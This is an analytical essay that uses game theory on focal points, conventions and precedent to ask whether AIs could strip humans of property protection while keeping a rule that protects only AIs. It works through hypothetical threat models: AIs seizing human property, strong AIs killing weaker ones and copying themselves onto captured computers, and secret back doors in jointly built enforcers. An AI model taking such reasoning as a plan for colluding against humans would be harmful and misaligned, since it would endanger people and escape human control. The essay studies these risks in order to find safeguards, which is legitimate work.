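# Whether a Norm That Protects AIs but Not Humans Would Hold: Focal Points, Precedent and Further Exclusion

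## What focal points, conventions and precedents are

Powerful AIs might one day stop protecting humans but go on protecting one another. Writers who take this possibility seriously disagree about whether the narrower rule would last. In their scenario, a rule against killing and stealing covers everybody until AIs run most of the economy and no longer need human labour or goodwill. The AIs then drop humans from the rule, take what humans own, and keep the rule among themselves.

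Some expect that a norm protecting AIs but not humans would end up being used against the AIs that made it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that each AI would have to wonder whether it was the next target. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says the argument does not depend on AIs wanting to hire humans. Others reply that "protect agents of my kind" is a clear rule, and that clear rules can last. Both sides draw on a theory, developed mostly in the 1950s and 1960s, of how people settle on one rule when several would work.

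A protection norm is a shared rule against killing members of some class or taking their property. The class it covers is its scope. The norm holds because third parties react when someone breaks it. A broad norm covers humans and other weak agents as well as strong ones, while a kind-only norm covers only the enforcers' own kind, in this case AIs.

### Coordination games

A protection norm relies on third parties to defend victims, and whom each should defend depends on whom it expects the others to defend. An AI that defends a victim alone may lose the fight, but it risks little if all the others join in.

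Two AIs, A and B, must each decide in advance whose attackers to resist. If they choose the same class to protect, each can count on the other. If they choose different classes, one will treat as a crime what the other considers normal, and they will fight. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B defends humans and AIs | B defends AIs only |
|---|---|---|
| A defends humans and AIs | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
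| A defends AIs only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two, at the top left and the bottom right. Making one more attractive does not remove the other. Suppose the AIs profit from human property, so each gets 3 at the bottom right. The top left is still an equilibrium, because an AI that switched alone would get 0 instead of 2.

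A cannot work out which to pick from rationality alone, even knowing that B is rational too. A's best choice depends on B's, which depends on what B thinks A will do, which depends on what B thinks A thinks B will do. The philosopher David Lewis worked through this regress in *Convention* (1969). An agent can take the other's point of view and use a belief about the other's beliefs to predict the other's action. But it needs some belief about action to start from, and the payoffs in a game like this one do not supply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) finds the same gap in most theories that trace some phenomenon to convention, since several alternatives are about equally good and general rational considerations do not determine which to choose.

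Agents are rarely certain of one another, so it matters how confident each has to be. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will defend everybody. Let *a* be A's payoff when both defend everybody, *b* its payoff from defending everybody alone, *c* its payoff from defending only AIs while B defends everybody, and *d* its payoff when both defend only AIs. Then defending everybody is the better bet for A when

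p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

In the table the threshold is one half. Lewis gives an example with a higher threshold, in which A's payoffs are a = 3, b = −26, c = 0, d = 1. Both agents would like to meet at the option worth 3, but A should try for it only if A is more than 0.9 confident that B will too, because trying alone gives A −26. If every AI stood to lose as much by standing up for humans on its own, a broad norm would last only if the AIs were nearly certain that others would follow it, even if they all preferred that norm.

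### Focal points and bright lines

The economist Thomas Schelling looked for the source of the first belief about action in the details that a payoff table leaves out. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), describes asking an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if neither person had been told the place or time and they could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling suspected that people from another town might have chosen a different place, but any answer is right if enough people give it.

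Grand Central is a focal point, or Schelling point, in this example because people choose it when each expects the others to expect it. An option becomes focal through mutual salience, which means that it stands out to everyone concerned and they know that it does. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* extends the idea to moral verdicts among very diverse agents, including AIs. The essay illustrates mutuality with two friends trying to meet in Paris. If only you have lost your phone, you can't tell whether your friend knows that you are both guessing. If the networks are down all over the city, you both know it and know that the other knows, so the Eiffel Tower at noon becomes a much better guess.

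The salient choice is not always the most popular one. People asked to name a positive number say 3, 7, 13 or 100, but when they are asked to name the number everybody else will name, they most often say 1, because there are many favourite numbers and only one smallest. Schelling found the same with maps on which people were trying to meet. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each chose a different one. On a map with several houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads, so they were probably not choosing the house on the first map just because houses catch the eye more.

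Focal points also work when interests diverge, which matters here because AIs would presumably disagree about which boundary suits them. In one of Schelling's games, two players win only if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Heads pays the first player $3 and the second $2, and tails pays the reverse. Of the 22 second players, 15 said heads, accepting the smaller prize because they expected the first players to expect it of them. Schelling's samples were small and, in his own word, unscientific, and controlled laboratory tests came later.

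Schelling next considers where a retreat can stop. An army that falls back to a river can expect its enemy to believe that it will stand there. If it falls back a mile further, there is nowhere left that anybody would expect it to stand. Similarly, a negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, but one who comes down to 49 seems likely to keep conceding. The best argument for a stopping place may be "If not here, where?", but even that argument is unavailable for a line that differs from its neighbours only by degree. Much of the disagreement about AIs is over whether a norm that protects only AIs is a recognisable stopping place, like the river, or differs only by degree from the alternatives, like 49 per cent.

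Poison gas is the clearest of Schelling's historical cases. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use it, largely without any explicit agreement. They might in principle have settled on limited use, such as only against soldiers, only by the defending side or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer to both sides. But each leaves open how much gas is allowed, where and in what circumstances, and enemies who can only guess at each other's rules are unlikely to answer those questions alike. "No gas" is a bright line, a limit that everyone can recognise and nobody can cross by just a little, so it leaves none of those questions open.

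By the late 1950s engineers could build nuclear weapons smaller than the largest ordinary bombs, which weakened the physical case for treating them as a separate class. Schelling (2005), in the Nobel lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, thought they were set apart by a tradition that they were different. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, called this a "false distinction" in 1953 and wanted to break it down, but it outlasted him. The Soviet Union later fought and lost a war in Afghanistan without anyone even raising the possibility of using nuclear weapons, as far as Schelling could tell. People who wanted to keep the distinction opposed even apparently harmless exceptions, such as nuclear blasts to dig canals, because these would get the world used to nuclear explosions.

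This history gives some support to the view that a kind-only norm would last, because the line held although it matched no sharp difference in destructive effect. Membership of a group, such as a nationality, can evidently serve as a bright line too. Schelling says that the United States could send Israel billions of dollars' worth of fuel and ammunition and seem less of a participant in a war than if it had sent one company of infantry.

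Schelling's early remarks on what happens after a breach favour the other camp. In 1960 he warned that breaking one rule may also weaken rules that are still intact, because it is evidence that no rule's authority is safe. He thought a first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war would substantially discredit the limit on using them "for all time". He was less sure in his 2005 lecture. He said we do not know whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea or Nixon had used it in Vietnam. The horror might have returned more strongly, or the weapons might have come to seem useful and ordinary. The tradition itself grew up after two cities were destroyed, so a terrible act can start a rule against repeating it.

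### Conventions and precedents

Lewis took Schelling's puzzles and asked what happens when the same kind of problem keeps coming back. The answer is a theory of convention. In a first, rough definition, a regularity in what the members of a population do in some recurring situation is a convention if three things are true:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
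3. everyone prefers to conform provided the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity is one of its solutions.

A regularity is a "solution" in the strict sense used here if each agent would do worse by departing from it alone and no agent would gain if another departed from it. Driving on the right is the standard example, and driving on the left would have worked as well if everybody had done it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats the tradition Lewis founded as the received view, while arguing that this view should also cover conventions between one person's earlier and later selves.

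The definition does not require a convention to be good. Hunters who could catch a stag together but always hunt rabbits separately have a convention of hunting rabbits, because no hunter gains by being the only one to turn up for the stag. Similarly, a norm that protects only AIs could persist even if every AI would be better off under one that also protected humans. It could also persist despite human objections if only AIs enforced it, because it would then depend only on what AIs expect of one another.

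Protection may not be a coordination problem at all, however. Lewis counts any settled division of land as a convention, on the hypothesis that nobody ever thinks it worth seizing a neighbour's portion, because the struggle, the bad example and the general loss of confidence always outweigh the gain. That hypothesis is reasonable among farmers of similar strength, but whether it holds between AIs and humans, or between a strong AI and a weak one, is in dispute. Lewis also considers partygoers who all dress alike, though some of them would love to see an enemy turn up in the wrong clothes. He declines to call this a convention because there is too much conflict in it. AIs that would each be pleased to see one particular rival stripped of protection are in a similar position.

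Lewis treats precedent as one source of salience. If two people met by luck at a certain corner yesterday and must meet again today, the corner now stands out, and each may go there because the other probably will. A precedent here means a past act that changes what agents expect in later cases they regard as similar. The act need not have happened, since a made-up story about two people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street would guide its hearers just as well as a true report.

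People can follow a precedent together only if they agree on which cases are similar, because no two cases are the same in every respect. Suppose I telephone you, the line drops, and I call back. The next day you telephone me and the line drops again. Yesterday's call set a precedent for me to call back, but also for the original caller to call back, which today means you. Lewis observes that there are always innumerable analogies between an old case and a new one, and that precedents are useful only because people mostly notice the same few. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, a paper on Hume and Lewis, generalises this idea by making salience the ground for projecting any past pattern onto new cases.

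### Two readings of an exclusion

Like the telephone case, the expulsion of humans would be a precedent that fits more than one description. Humans in the scenario are both weak and not AIs, so an AI that looks back on the event can read it as "the weak may be expelled" or as "non-AIs may be expelled", and both readings fit perfectly.

The two readings differ when the next possible target is an ageing AI that newer systems have overtaken but that still owns a lot. On the first reading, it is in the same position as the humans were, and the other AIs may well expect one another to tolerate an attack on it. On the second, it is a member like any other, and an attack on it breaches the norm. The dispute over kind-only norms is largely about which reading the AIs would expect one another to adopt.

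Further cases could settle the matter. Lewis holds that several precedents are better than one, partly because the differences between them remove ambiguity. If people have seen many dropped calls, and the original caller rang back every time, they stop considering the other rule. Similarly, if the AIs had defended a weak AI against a strong one several times, "non-AIs may be expelled" would be the only reading that fit every case. If they had once failed to defend a weak AI, "the weak may be expelled" would become more plausible. Right after the expulsion of humans, there might be few such cases.

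Schelling's warning about unbroken rules suggests another, more general way to read the exclusion of humans, as evidence that a strong enough group can change who is protected. This reading applies even if the next victims do not resemble humans. It would worry strong AIs as well as weak ones, but it does not indicate who would be excluded next, so it gives would-be attackers little to coordinate on.

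### Equilibrium, arrival and survival

Arguments about the kind-only norm often conflate three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the norm is an equilibrium, meaning that each AI does best to uphold it if the others do. In the table above, both the kind-only norm and the broad norm are equilibria. With more rows and columns, so would be norms that protect only "AIs above a certain size" or "AIs built before a certain date". Showing that a rule is an equilibrium therefore shows only that it is one of the candidates.

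Whether agents would arrive at a norm depends on salience and history. Schelling insisted that a priori reasoning cannot settle how well people will converge, and that this part of game theory depends on evidence. A rule can be stable in theory and never come into force because nobody expects anyone else to think of it. Lewis points out that a convention may also begin by luck and be no weaker for it later.

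An established convention sustains itself because people who see others conform expect them to keep doing so, and therefore conform too. How large a shock it can survive depends on the confidence threshold worked out earlier. With the payoffs in the table, an AI's best choice changes only when it thinks the other has more likely than not abandoned the rule. At the 0.9 threshold in Lewis's harsher example, a drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 is enough, and one unpunished theft might cause that. Some shocks change the payoffs instead. If one AI grows so strong that it no longer needs the others' help, it loses nothing by failing to match them, and the kind-only norm stops being an equilibrium for that AI, however confident the rest remain.

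## The case that excluding humans would endanger the AIs that did it

The argument that AIs would endanger themselves by excluding humans began as an argument about uploads, which are software models of individual human brains. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected uploads to flood the labour market and push wages down, because an upload can copy itself cheaply and the copy needs no schooling. Ordinary people could stop working and live on what they owned, including loans to the uploads. Hanson then had to explain why the uploads would keep repaying those loans instead of taking everything by force.

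### Short people, tall people and retirees

Hanson answered that most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members coordinated, but they rarely try. Our children could refuse to repay their student loans or to pay for our pensions, and short people could rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. Short people don't, Hanson argued, because they know that if they kill the tall tonight, "all the blond people might go next week", and because they have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. Hanson therefore recommended letting uploads live, work, borrow and trade alongside everyone else, and warned against banishing them to space or treating them as property. A footnote extends the reasoning to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

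AIs may not have human friends in the relevant sense, so the argument would have to rest mainly on their worry about who goes next. Hanson's choice of height also favors his argument, because height varies by degree and a massacre of the tall would have no natural stopping point. A sharp line between victims and killers might make a second massacre seem less likely.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson quoted the passage to readers who were worried about robots exterminating humans, and described the drawbacks of such an attack for the attackers. Everyone outside a small group could always agree to kill or enslave its members. Workers could do it to retirees, who produce nothing and own a good deal. But organising an attack takes resources, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. One attack also makes the next easier to organise, which gives everyone more reason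 to fear becoming a victim later. Hanson counts that fear among the drawbacks of the first attack. Attacking people who are well integrated into society has further drawbacks, because they hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other groups to attack instead.

The second attack is easier to organize than the first. If a hundred equally powerful agents have all committed to punishing theft, anyone who wants to organize a robbery of some of the others needs a majority of 51, and any agent they approach might report the plot. A recruit who keeps quiet is also at risk, since the others may punish silence. Once a plot has succeeded, the survivors have seen a majority form, so each has more reason to expect the others to join next time, which makes joining safer. The next plot also needs fewer recruits. If the first removed twenty agents, a majority of the remaining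 eighty is only 41.

The argument holds even if some members feel perfectly safe. If sixty of the hundred think they might be among the next victims, the forty who feel secure are too few to form a majority.

The example of retirees is weaker evidence than it seems. Young workers leave retirees alone partly because they love their parents, and AIs might feel nothing similar about humans. Young workers also expect to grow old themselves, and it matters a great deal whether AIs have an equivalent expectation.

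### Secure property as the focal point

Guive Assadi applies the argument directly to AIs and proposes that the law should let them earn wages and own things. Assadi has a professional stake in continued AI development as chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories. But the proposal might not suit such companies. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, has wondered whether it amounts to a disguised pause on AI development, since there is less reason to pay for building an AI that can demand wages for its work.

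Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Fellow feeling is part of why they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that seizing everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property everywhere. Owners in other states would wonder whether they were next. A restaurant owner who thinks somebody may take the restaurant tomorrow has little reason to clean the floors today. Even people whose property stayed safe would find less to buy, because others would have stopped working and investing.

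On this view, the security of property is the focal point. Owners respect one another's holdings because each expects the others to, and seizing anyone's property damages that expectation. Assadi concludes that the protection does not depend on affection, the balance of force or trade between owners. It would therefore cover humans who did no work and lived on rents and dividends.

Hanson worried about who would be attacked next. Assadi adds that even AIs nobody would dare attack would lose, because they would live in a poorer economy. The size of that loss is uncertain. Assadi's leading example of economic collapse is Russia under War Communism, when the Bolsheviks took property from nearly every class of owner. A seizure confined to one class might frighten the remaining owners much less.

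Filan doubted that Alaska was a good guide. Alaskans own guns and would fight back. They also do useful work, and would do less of it if their property weren't secure. And Filan saw Alaskans as roughly similar to people like Filan, so a threat to one group is easy to see as a threat to the other. These things might not be true of humans in an economy where AIs do everything that matters. Assadi replied that weak groups, such as insurgents, often make conquest difficult, and Filan added that as the AIs' possessions became more valuable, it might be easier for humans to destroy something valuable. Neither put much weight on these points, and Assadi relied instead on the similarity between humans and the weaker AIs.

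Assadi denies that respect for property is a human instinct. Many hunter-gatherer bands expect a successful hunter to hand over the kill, and they ridicule, ostracise and occasionally murder those who refuse. If property rights instead come from the need to coordinate in a large economy, AIs with no human instincts could have the same reason to keep them. But these bands also show that a society can live for a very long time with a rule that stops its most productive members from keeping what they produce, and that what people regard as secure depends on the rule they are used to.

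Assadi expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their skills are uneven. A system may solve olympiad mathematics problems and still struggle to book a flight. AIs would therefore work alongside people and acquire property under existing law, so they would grow used to that law and have a lot invested in it by the time human labour is worthless. They could still switch to a different rule. Assadi considers three alternatives, including property rights for AIs only, but doubts that the benefits of switching would outweigh the drawbacks.

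A November 2026 version of this argument emphasizes what AIs would gain from legal protection more. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a social contract under which deleting an AI would be a crime and each AI would own the computing resources it needs and its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sekatskaya thinks AIs would rebel mainly because humans can switch them off. But the proposal also includes a right against interference by other artificial systems, so AIs could value the contract partly as protection from one another. They might, however, get that protection from a contract among AIs alone. Sekatskaya's example of a norm that any social species is likely to adopt is a rule against killing members of one's own group.

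### The argument in steps

The versions differ in emphasis, but they can share one set of premises:

1. There are many AIs with property, and none can defeat all the others or do without them.
2. Each AI depends on the others to respect its property, and gains when they work, invest and trade.
3. AIs predict one another's conduct partly from past conduct, so a seizure of human property would make them expect seizures from AIs.
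4. Enough AIs expect to be vulnerable at some point, or depend on others who do, that no majority can form without them.
5. For these AIs, the expected losses from later seizures and from lost trust outweigh their share of what humans own.
6. AIs that foresee this will refuse to join a seizure and will expect one another to refuse.

This argument does not depend on humans being useful. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by contrast, bases peace on the gains from trade between humans and AIs, and argues that human labour could stay worth buying for longer than many expect. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that takes only part of what humans make, or even pays them in advance, so that they keep producing.

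Defenders of a kind-only norm reject the premise about prediction. An AI deciding whether to trade with another wants to know how the other treats its partners. If the other has robbed humans, a cautious AI may see it as an agent that keeps agreements only while it has to. But if it has kept every bargain with AIs for years and robbed only humans, a potential partner might reasonably judge it by its record with AIs. Sparing humans would then earn it little extra trust.

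The last step has a separate problem. Leaving humans alone may be best for the AIs as a group, but each AI chooses only for itself. If an AI expects the seizure to succeed whatever it does, staying out would lose it a share of the proceeds and might annoy the winners, and the precedent would be set anyway. Fear of the precedent gives an AI a reason to refuse only if its refusal might help stop the seizure. General resistance and general seizure are therefore both equilibria, like the two norms in the earlier table. The argument explains why AIs might want to stay in the first equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

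Filan raised a related worry, that an AI might rob humans even if no AI had good reason to. If each of a hundred AIs independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Once one had, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that such a chain reaction could happen and called it somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to prevent it. That would work if the other AIs punished the first theft, because doing so would set a precedent for enforcement. The fear of unravelling gives them a motive to punish it, provided they expect one another to help.

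### How large the danger has to be

Whether the losses outweigh the gains depends heavily on how much humans own. Suppose 100 equal AIs own 99 per cent of all wealth and humans own 1 per cent. If the AIs take everything humans have and divide it equally, each AI's holding rises from 0.99 per cent of the total to 1 per cent, but each also accepts some added risk of later losing everything. If that added risk is above 1 per cent, the seizure lowers each AI's expected holding.

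Now suppose that humans own half. Each AI's holding doubles, from 0.5 to 1 per cent, and the risk would have to exceed 50 per cent before the AIs did better to refrain. In general, if humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth and the seizure brings each AI a probability *q* of losing everything, an AI expects to do worse by seizing when

1 − q < 1 − h, which is the same as q > h.

The number of AIs cancels out, so the break-even risk is the share of wealth that humans own. This assumes that an AI values every unit of wealth equally. The last column below instead assumes a cautious AI, for which the value of wealth rises only with the square root of the amount.

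| Share owned by humans | Each AI's holding before and after | Break-even risk | Break-even risk for a cautious AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% → 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% → 1% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5% → 1% | 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.1% → 1% | 90% | 68% |

The argument is therefore weaker the more humans own, and at first they own nearly everything. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property by earning higher wages and investing them. If that happens peacefully, human wealth may eventually be too small to be worth the danger of seizing it. Before then, human labour and armies may protect human owners. People would be vulnerable if they still owned a large share but could no longer do useful work or defend themselves, and a rapid transition could put them in that position.

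A fall in production would also count against seizure. If frightened owners cut back so much that total wealth fell by 2 per cent, AIs that had taken the humans' 1 per cent would be poorer than before, even with no risk of further expulsions. If humans owned half, a 30 per cent fall in total wealth would lower the break-even risk from 50 to about 29 per cent.

The argument is harder to apply because only the risk added by the seizure counts against it. If each AI already has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything to newer systems whatever happens to humans, taking the human 1 per cent leaves it worse off on average only if doing so pushes that chance above 20.8 per cent. Impatient AIs would also accept more risk. An AI that gives a distant loss a tenth of the weight of an immediate one would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of it to get the same 1 per cent.

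It also matters who would profit from later expulsions. Suppose that after robbing humans, the hundred AIs expel ten of their own, chosen at random, and share out the proceeds. Each AI has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and a 90 per cent chance of seeing its holding rise from 1 per cent to about 1.11 per cent. If the purge destroys no wealth, each AI's average holding is still 1 per cent, so an AI that cares only about averages loses nothing. The fear of being next would therefore deter AIs from robbing humans only if they are cautious, expect a fight that destroys wealth, or think that others, most obviously newer AIs, will profit next time.

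### Obsolescence

Assadi and Filan considered this argument using an example with three grades of AI. A is the least capable, B is in the middle and C is the most capable. Humans are less capable than all three, and the AIs divide the economy's work among themselves. Assadi suggested that if B and C robbed humans, A would see that they might rob it next.

Filan asked why it should. The AIs could make usefulness the test for who keeps their property. The others would then exclude humans for contributing nothing, while A would keep its property because it does some useful work. This rule is easy to state and gives working AIs no immediate reason to worry.

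Assadi answered that A will not always be useful. One day better systems will do all of A's work more cheaply, leaving A with savings but nothing to offer, like the humans it helped to rob. B can expect the same later, and so can C if AI progress continues. A rule that takes property from those who are no longer useful is therefore bad for anyone who expects to retire. An AI could expect to become obsolete, much as a young worker expects to grow old, without having any human feelings.

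This argument is stronger than a general worry about precedent because it identifies the next victims and who would profit. What A lost would go to newer AIs, so A could not count on a share. However, the argument assumes that the AIs would treat the exclusion of humans as a precedent for excluding others based on their usefulness, rather than on what kind of being they are.

Filan noticed that the argument now depended on AI progress continuing after humans had become obsolete, and on new AIs differing from old ones. Both thought this plausible, but they discussed ways it might fail. For example, engineers might eventually extract all the intelligence that a given amount of matter can support. Assadi replied that economies also change for social reasons, such as new ways of running large companies or changes in fashion. The AIs best at making one year's popular rubber bracelets might not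 be the best at making the next year's. Assadi described this as speculative, and it is a weak basis for expecting every AI to fear obsolescence.

The more serious objection is that A might never become useless if it can keep upgrading itself, so it would have less reason to protect those who are. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can design them for it and keep full records of their training, while human brains did not evolve to be upgraded. Assadi pointed out that a digital copy of a human brain would share some of those advantages. But even if humans could be upgraded at great expense, AIs that could upgrade cheaply would worry less about becoming obsolete, and the argument relies on that worry to protect humans.

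An AI's goals also affect whether the fear of obsolescence restrains it. Assadi says that even an AI that wants only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. Such an AI might spend its savings on paperclips shortly before it became obsolete. It would then have little left for anyone to take, unless it cared whether others later melted the paperclips down. The fear restrains AIs that expect to hold wealth long after they stop earning, and nobody knows how many will.

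### If the strongest AIs have nothing to fear

Assadi argues that even if the strongest AIs knew that nothing would ever overtake them, they would still depend on AIs that do have something to fear. If the strongest robbed humans, the weaker AIs might refuse to work or demand higher wages to make up for the danger. The strongest could survive a general strike, but the cost of labour might exceed what they had taken from humans.

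In Filan's example, the strongest AIs make up 60 per cent of the workforce, weaker AIs make up 40 per cent and there are no human workers. If the weaker AIs went on strike, the strongest could kill them and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors cannot do this, since taking Alaska would not turn Alaskans into copies of the invaders. Copying makes attack more tempting and could leave the strikers with no bargaining power.

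Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land. Weak AIs that knew an attack was coming might destroy the data centre they ran on, leaving nothing to capture. Filan expected owners to protect computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi countered that the effort spent protecting each machine has almost certainly fallen over the history of computing, from locked rooms to laptops that people drop. They agreed that this was an open empirical question. An average that includes laptops is weak evidence about data centres worth fighting a war over, and weak AIs could threaten to destroy a data centre only if they controlled the machines they run on.

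Assadi had a better reply, based on the economics of small models. Simple, repetitive work does not justify running an enormous model, so an efficient economy may always include many small ones. If the strongest AIs killed the present small models, they would have to build new ones to do the same jobs. Filan accepted this, and it does show that copies of the strongest AIs would be a wasteful replacement for some workers. But the strongest AIs would have kept the old models' savings, so the new models would start with none. Their builders could also try to make them indifferent to property, and workers who do not care about property have no reason to strike over it. The fallback therefore depends on weaker AIs that own things, mind losing them and are expensive to replace.

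This argument fails completely for an AI or a tightly coordinated group that needs nobody else, as Assadi accepts. Assadi's essay puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software so quickly that they soon outpace the rest of the economy, at 5 to 10 per cent. In the interview, Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the remaining risk comes from an AI that could take everyone's property without needing anyone's work or trust afterwards.

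## The case that a rule protecting only AIs would hold

AIs that rob humans have little to fear from the precedent unless they expect another robbery to follow. That expectation may depend on how sharply the first victims differ from everyone else. If the boundary between humans and AIs is obvious, and clearer than any boundary among the remaining AIs, the AIs can treat the robbery as a special case. The boundary would be a natural stopping point, like the river in Schelling's example of the retreating army. Anyone who later proposed robbing the older AIs could not assume that the others would join in as readily as before.

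### Why a clear line helps the excluders

The same boundary also makes the first robbery easier to organise. In the earlier example of a hundred equal agents, a plotter had to recruit 51 of them, and any one of them might report the plot. But if every AI expects the other AIs to side with AIs, one can start the robbery and the rest will join in or stand aside. There is no plot to report, and an AI that defends the humans may be punished instead of the robbers. A clear line therefore weakens both supposed protections for humans, the difficulty of organising a first attack and the fear of a second.

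Humans who accept this have a reason to keep the line between humans and AIs blurred. They would be safer among a wide range of AIs and human-machine combinations with no obvious dividing point. Trade and friendship between humans and AIs would also help, by making it harder to guess who would side with whom. The worst arrangement would be to give humans and AIs separate laws from the start, or to have them live under separate systems like foreign nations. Assadi similarly thinks AIs are most likely to rob humans if a powerful and sharply bounded AI society suddenly encounters human society. Assadi adds that denying AIs all rights would also divide AIs from humans, because it would unite AIs against the people who had enslaved them.

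This advice is hard to follow consistently. In the AXRP interview, Assadi suggests that companies might keep a share of what their AIs earn, so that building them stays profitable. That would be a special rule for AIs, as would Sekatskaya's proposal to make deleting an AI a crime. Both rules may be sensible, but they would publicly mark AIs as a separate class in law. Some differences would also remain under any law, since only AIs can copy themselves.

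### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs would not regard robbing humans as theft. They argue this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. If one of them then took human property, the other would have no more reason to distrust it than you have to distrust a farmer who collects eggs from a hen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all AIs to greatly prefer respecting only AIs' property to pretending that slow, stupid primates control nearly everything.

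The farmer's neighbours learn nothing about how he would treat their property from watching him collect eggs, because nobody ever thought the eggs belonged to the hen. Human property would be different. On Assadi's picture, by the time of the robbery AIs would have spent decades buying things from humans, investing alongside them and relying on the same courts. An AI that took human property would be breaking a rule it had itself used, and other AIs that relied on that rule might well worry about their own property.

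A few generations of AIs later, however, the robbery might be as unremarkable as collecting eggs, because new AIs would never have known a world in which humans owned things. The comparison therefore better supports the claim that a kind-only norm could survive once established than the claim that AIs could move to one safely.

### Reading each other's minds

AIs might not need to judge one another by past conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds to check whether a potential partner intends to steal. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves so that other AIs could easily see they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests. Humans could not take part in such deals. They probably couldn't propose a trustworthy design of their own, or tell an honest proposal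 from one that would cheat them.

Filan and Assadi discussed a related ability on AXRP: running an accurate simulation of another person. Assadi agreed that this would be useful. Before going into business with someone, you could run the simulation through a thousand situations and see whether it ever defrauded you.

Techniques like these would undermine the premise that AIs predict one another's conduct partly from past behavior. An AI that had robbed humans could open itself to inspection and show that it did not intend to rob AIs. Its partners would then not need to draw conclusions from what it did to the humans.

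Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. In bargaining theory, even fully rational parties can fail to reach or keep an agreement because they may be unable to reveal private information credibly without losing an advantage, or because they often cannot bind their future selves. Some people expect AIs to solve both problems by sharing their source code, but Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. If the parties built an enforcer together, one might secretly add a back door that a less sophisticated party might fail to find. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans do, but not so well that they stop relying on one another's records.

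These replies make perfect trust between AIs look unlikely, but a norm that protects only AIs may not need perfect trust. Even a rough inspection might distinguish an AI that robs anyone weaker than itself from one that robs only humans. The possibility of hidden flaws is a bigger problem for the norm, because it would put less capable AIs in much the same position as humans. A weak AI that cannot tell whether the enforcer it helped to build will protect it has less reason to feel safe under the norm.

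Inspection would also help to sustain a broad norm. An AI could let others verify that it would never rob anyone, including humans, and AIs that feared a precedent would have a reason to ask for this. Humans would not need to be as transparent as AIs to keep what they own, because they mainly need the AIs to restrain themselves, which other AIs could verify. Someone who lives on rents and dividends makes few promises that an AI would need to check.

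### Mice, Amazon and the ice-cream seller

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask readers to imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with the options, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power. They argue that the original arrangement is too far from equilibrium to last, though they don't claim to know when this would happen or what government would follow. They think the same of a world in which AIs do everything and humans own most of the property.

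Assadi's counterexample is a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people with software and legal structures that the seller might not understand even after ten years of lessons, but it does not take his ice cream. Assadi concludes that people can take part in commerce they understand even when others use more complicated kinds, and that humans would need only simple property rights to stay alive and keep their wealth. Assadi adds that this requires both sides to have started out in the same system of property rights. Nobody could explain such a system to the mice, whereas humans invented the one AIs would join.

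But the ice-cream seller is safe largely because of courts and police that Amazon does not control, staffed by people a lot like him. If AIs staffed Amazon, the courts and the police, this would be much less reassuring. The example shows that a large gap in sophistication need not lead to robbery if somebody else will defend the weaker party.

The comparison with mice is also imperfect, because many owners today could not manage or defend what they own. A baby can inherit a house, and a trustee who stole it would go to prison. The baby's rights last because adults enforce them, and most of those adults care about babies. Human owners in an AI economy would likewise depend on third parties to enforce their rights, but those third parties might not care about them.

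Filan suggested that AIs might gain a new ability that separates them from humans as sharply as language separates humans from ants. People can't hire ants to clean pipes because ants can't understand the offer. It would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every ability of this kind. AIs that gained the next one might deal only with others that had it.

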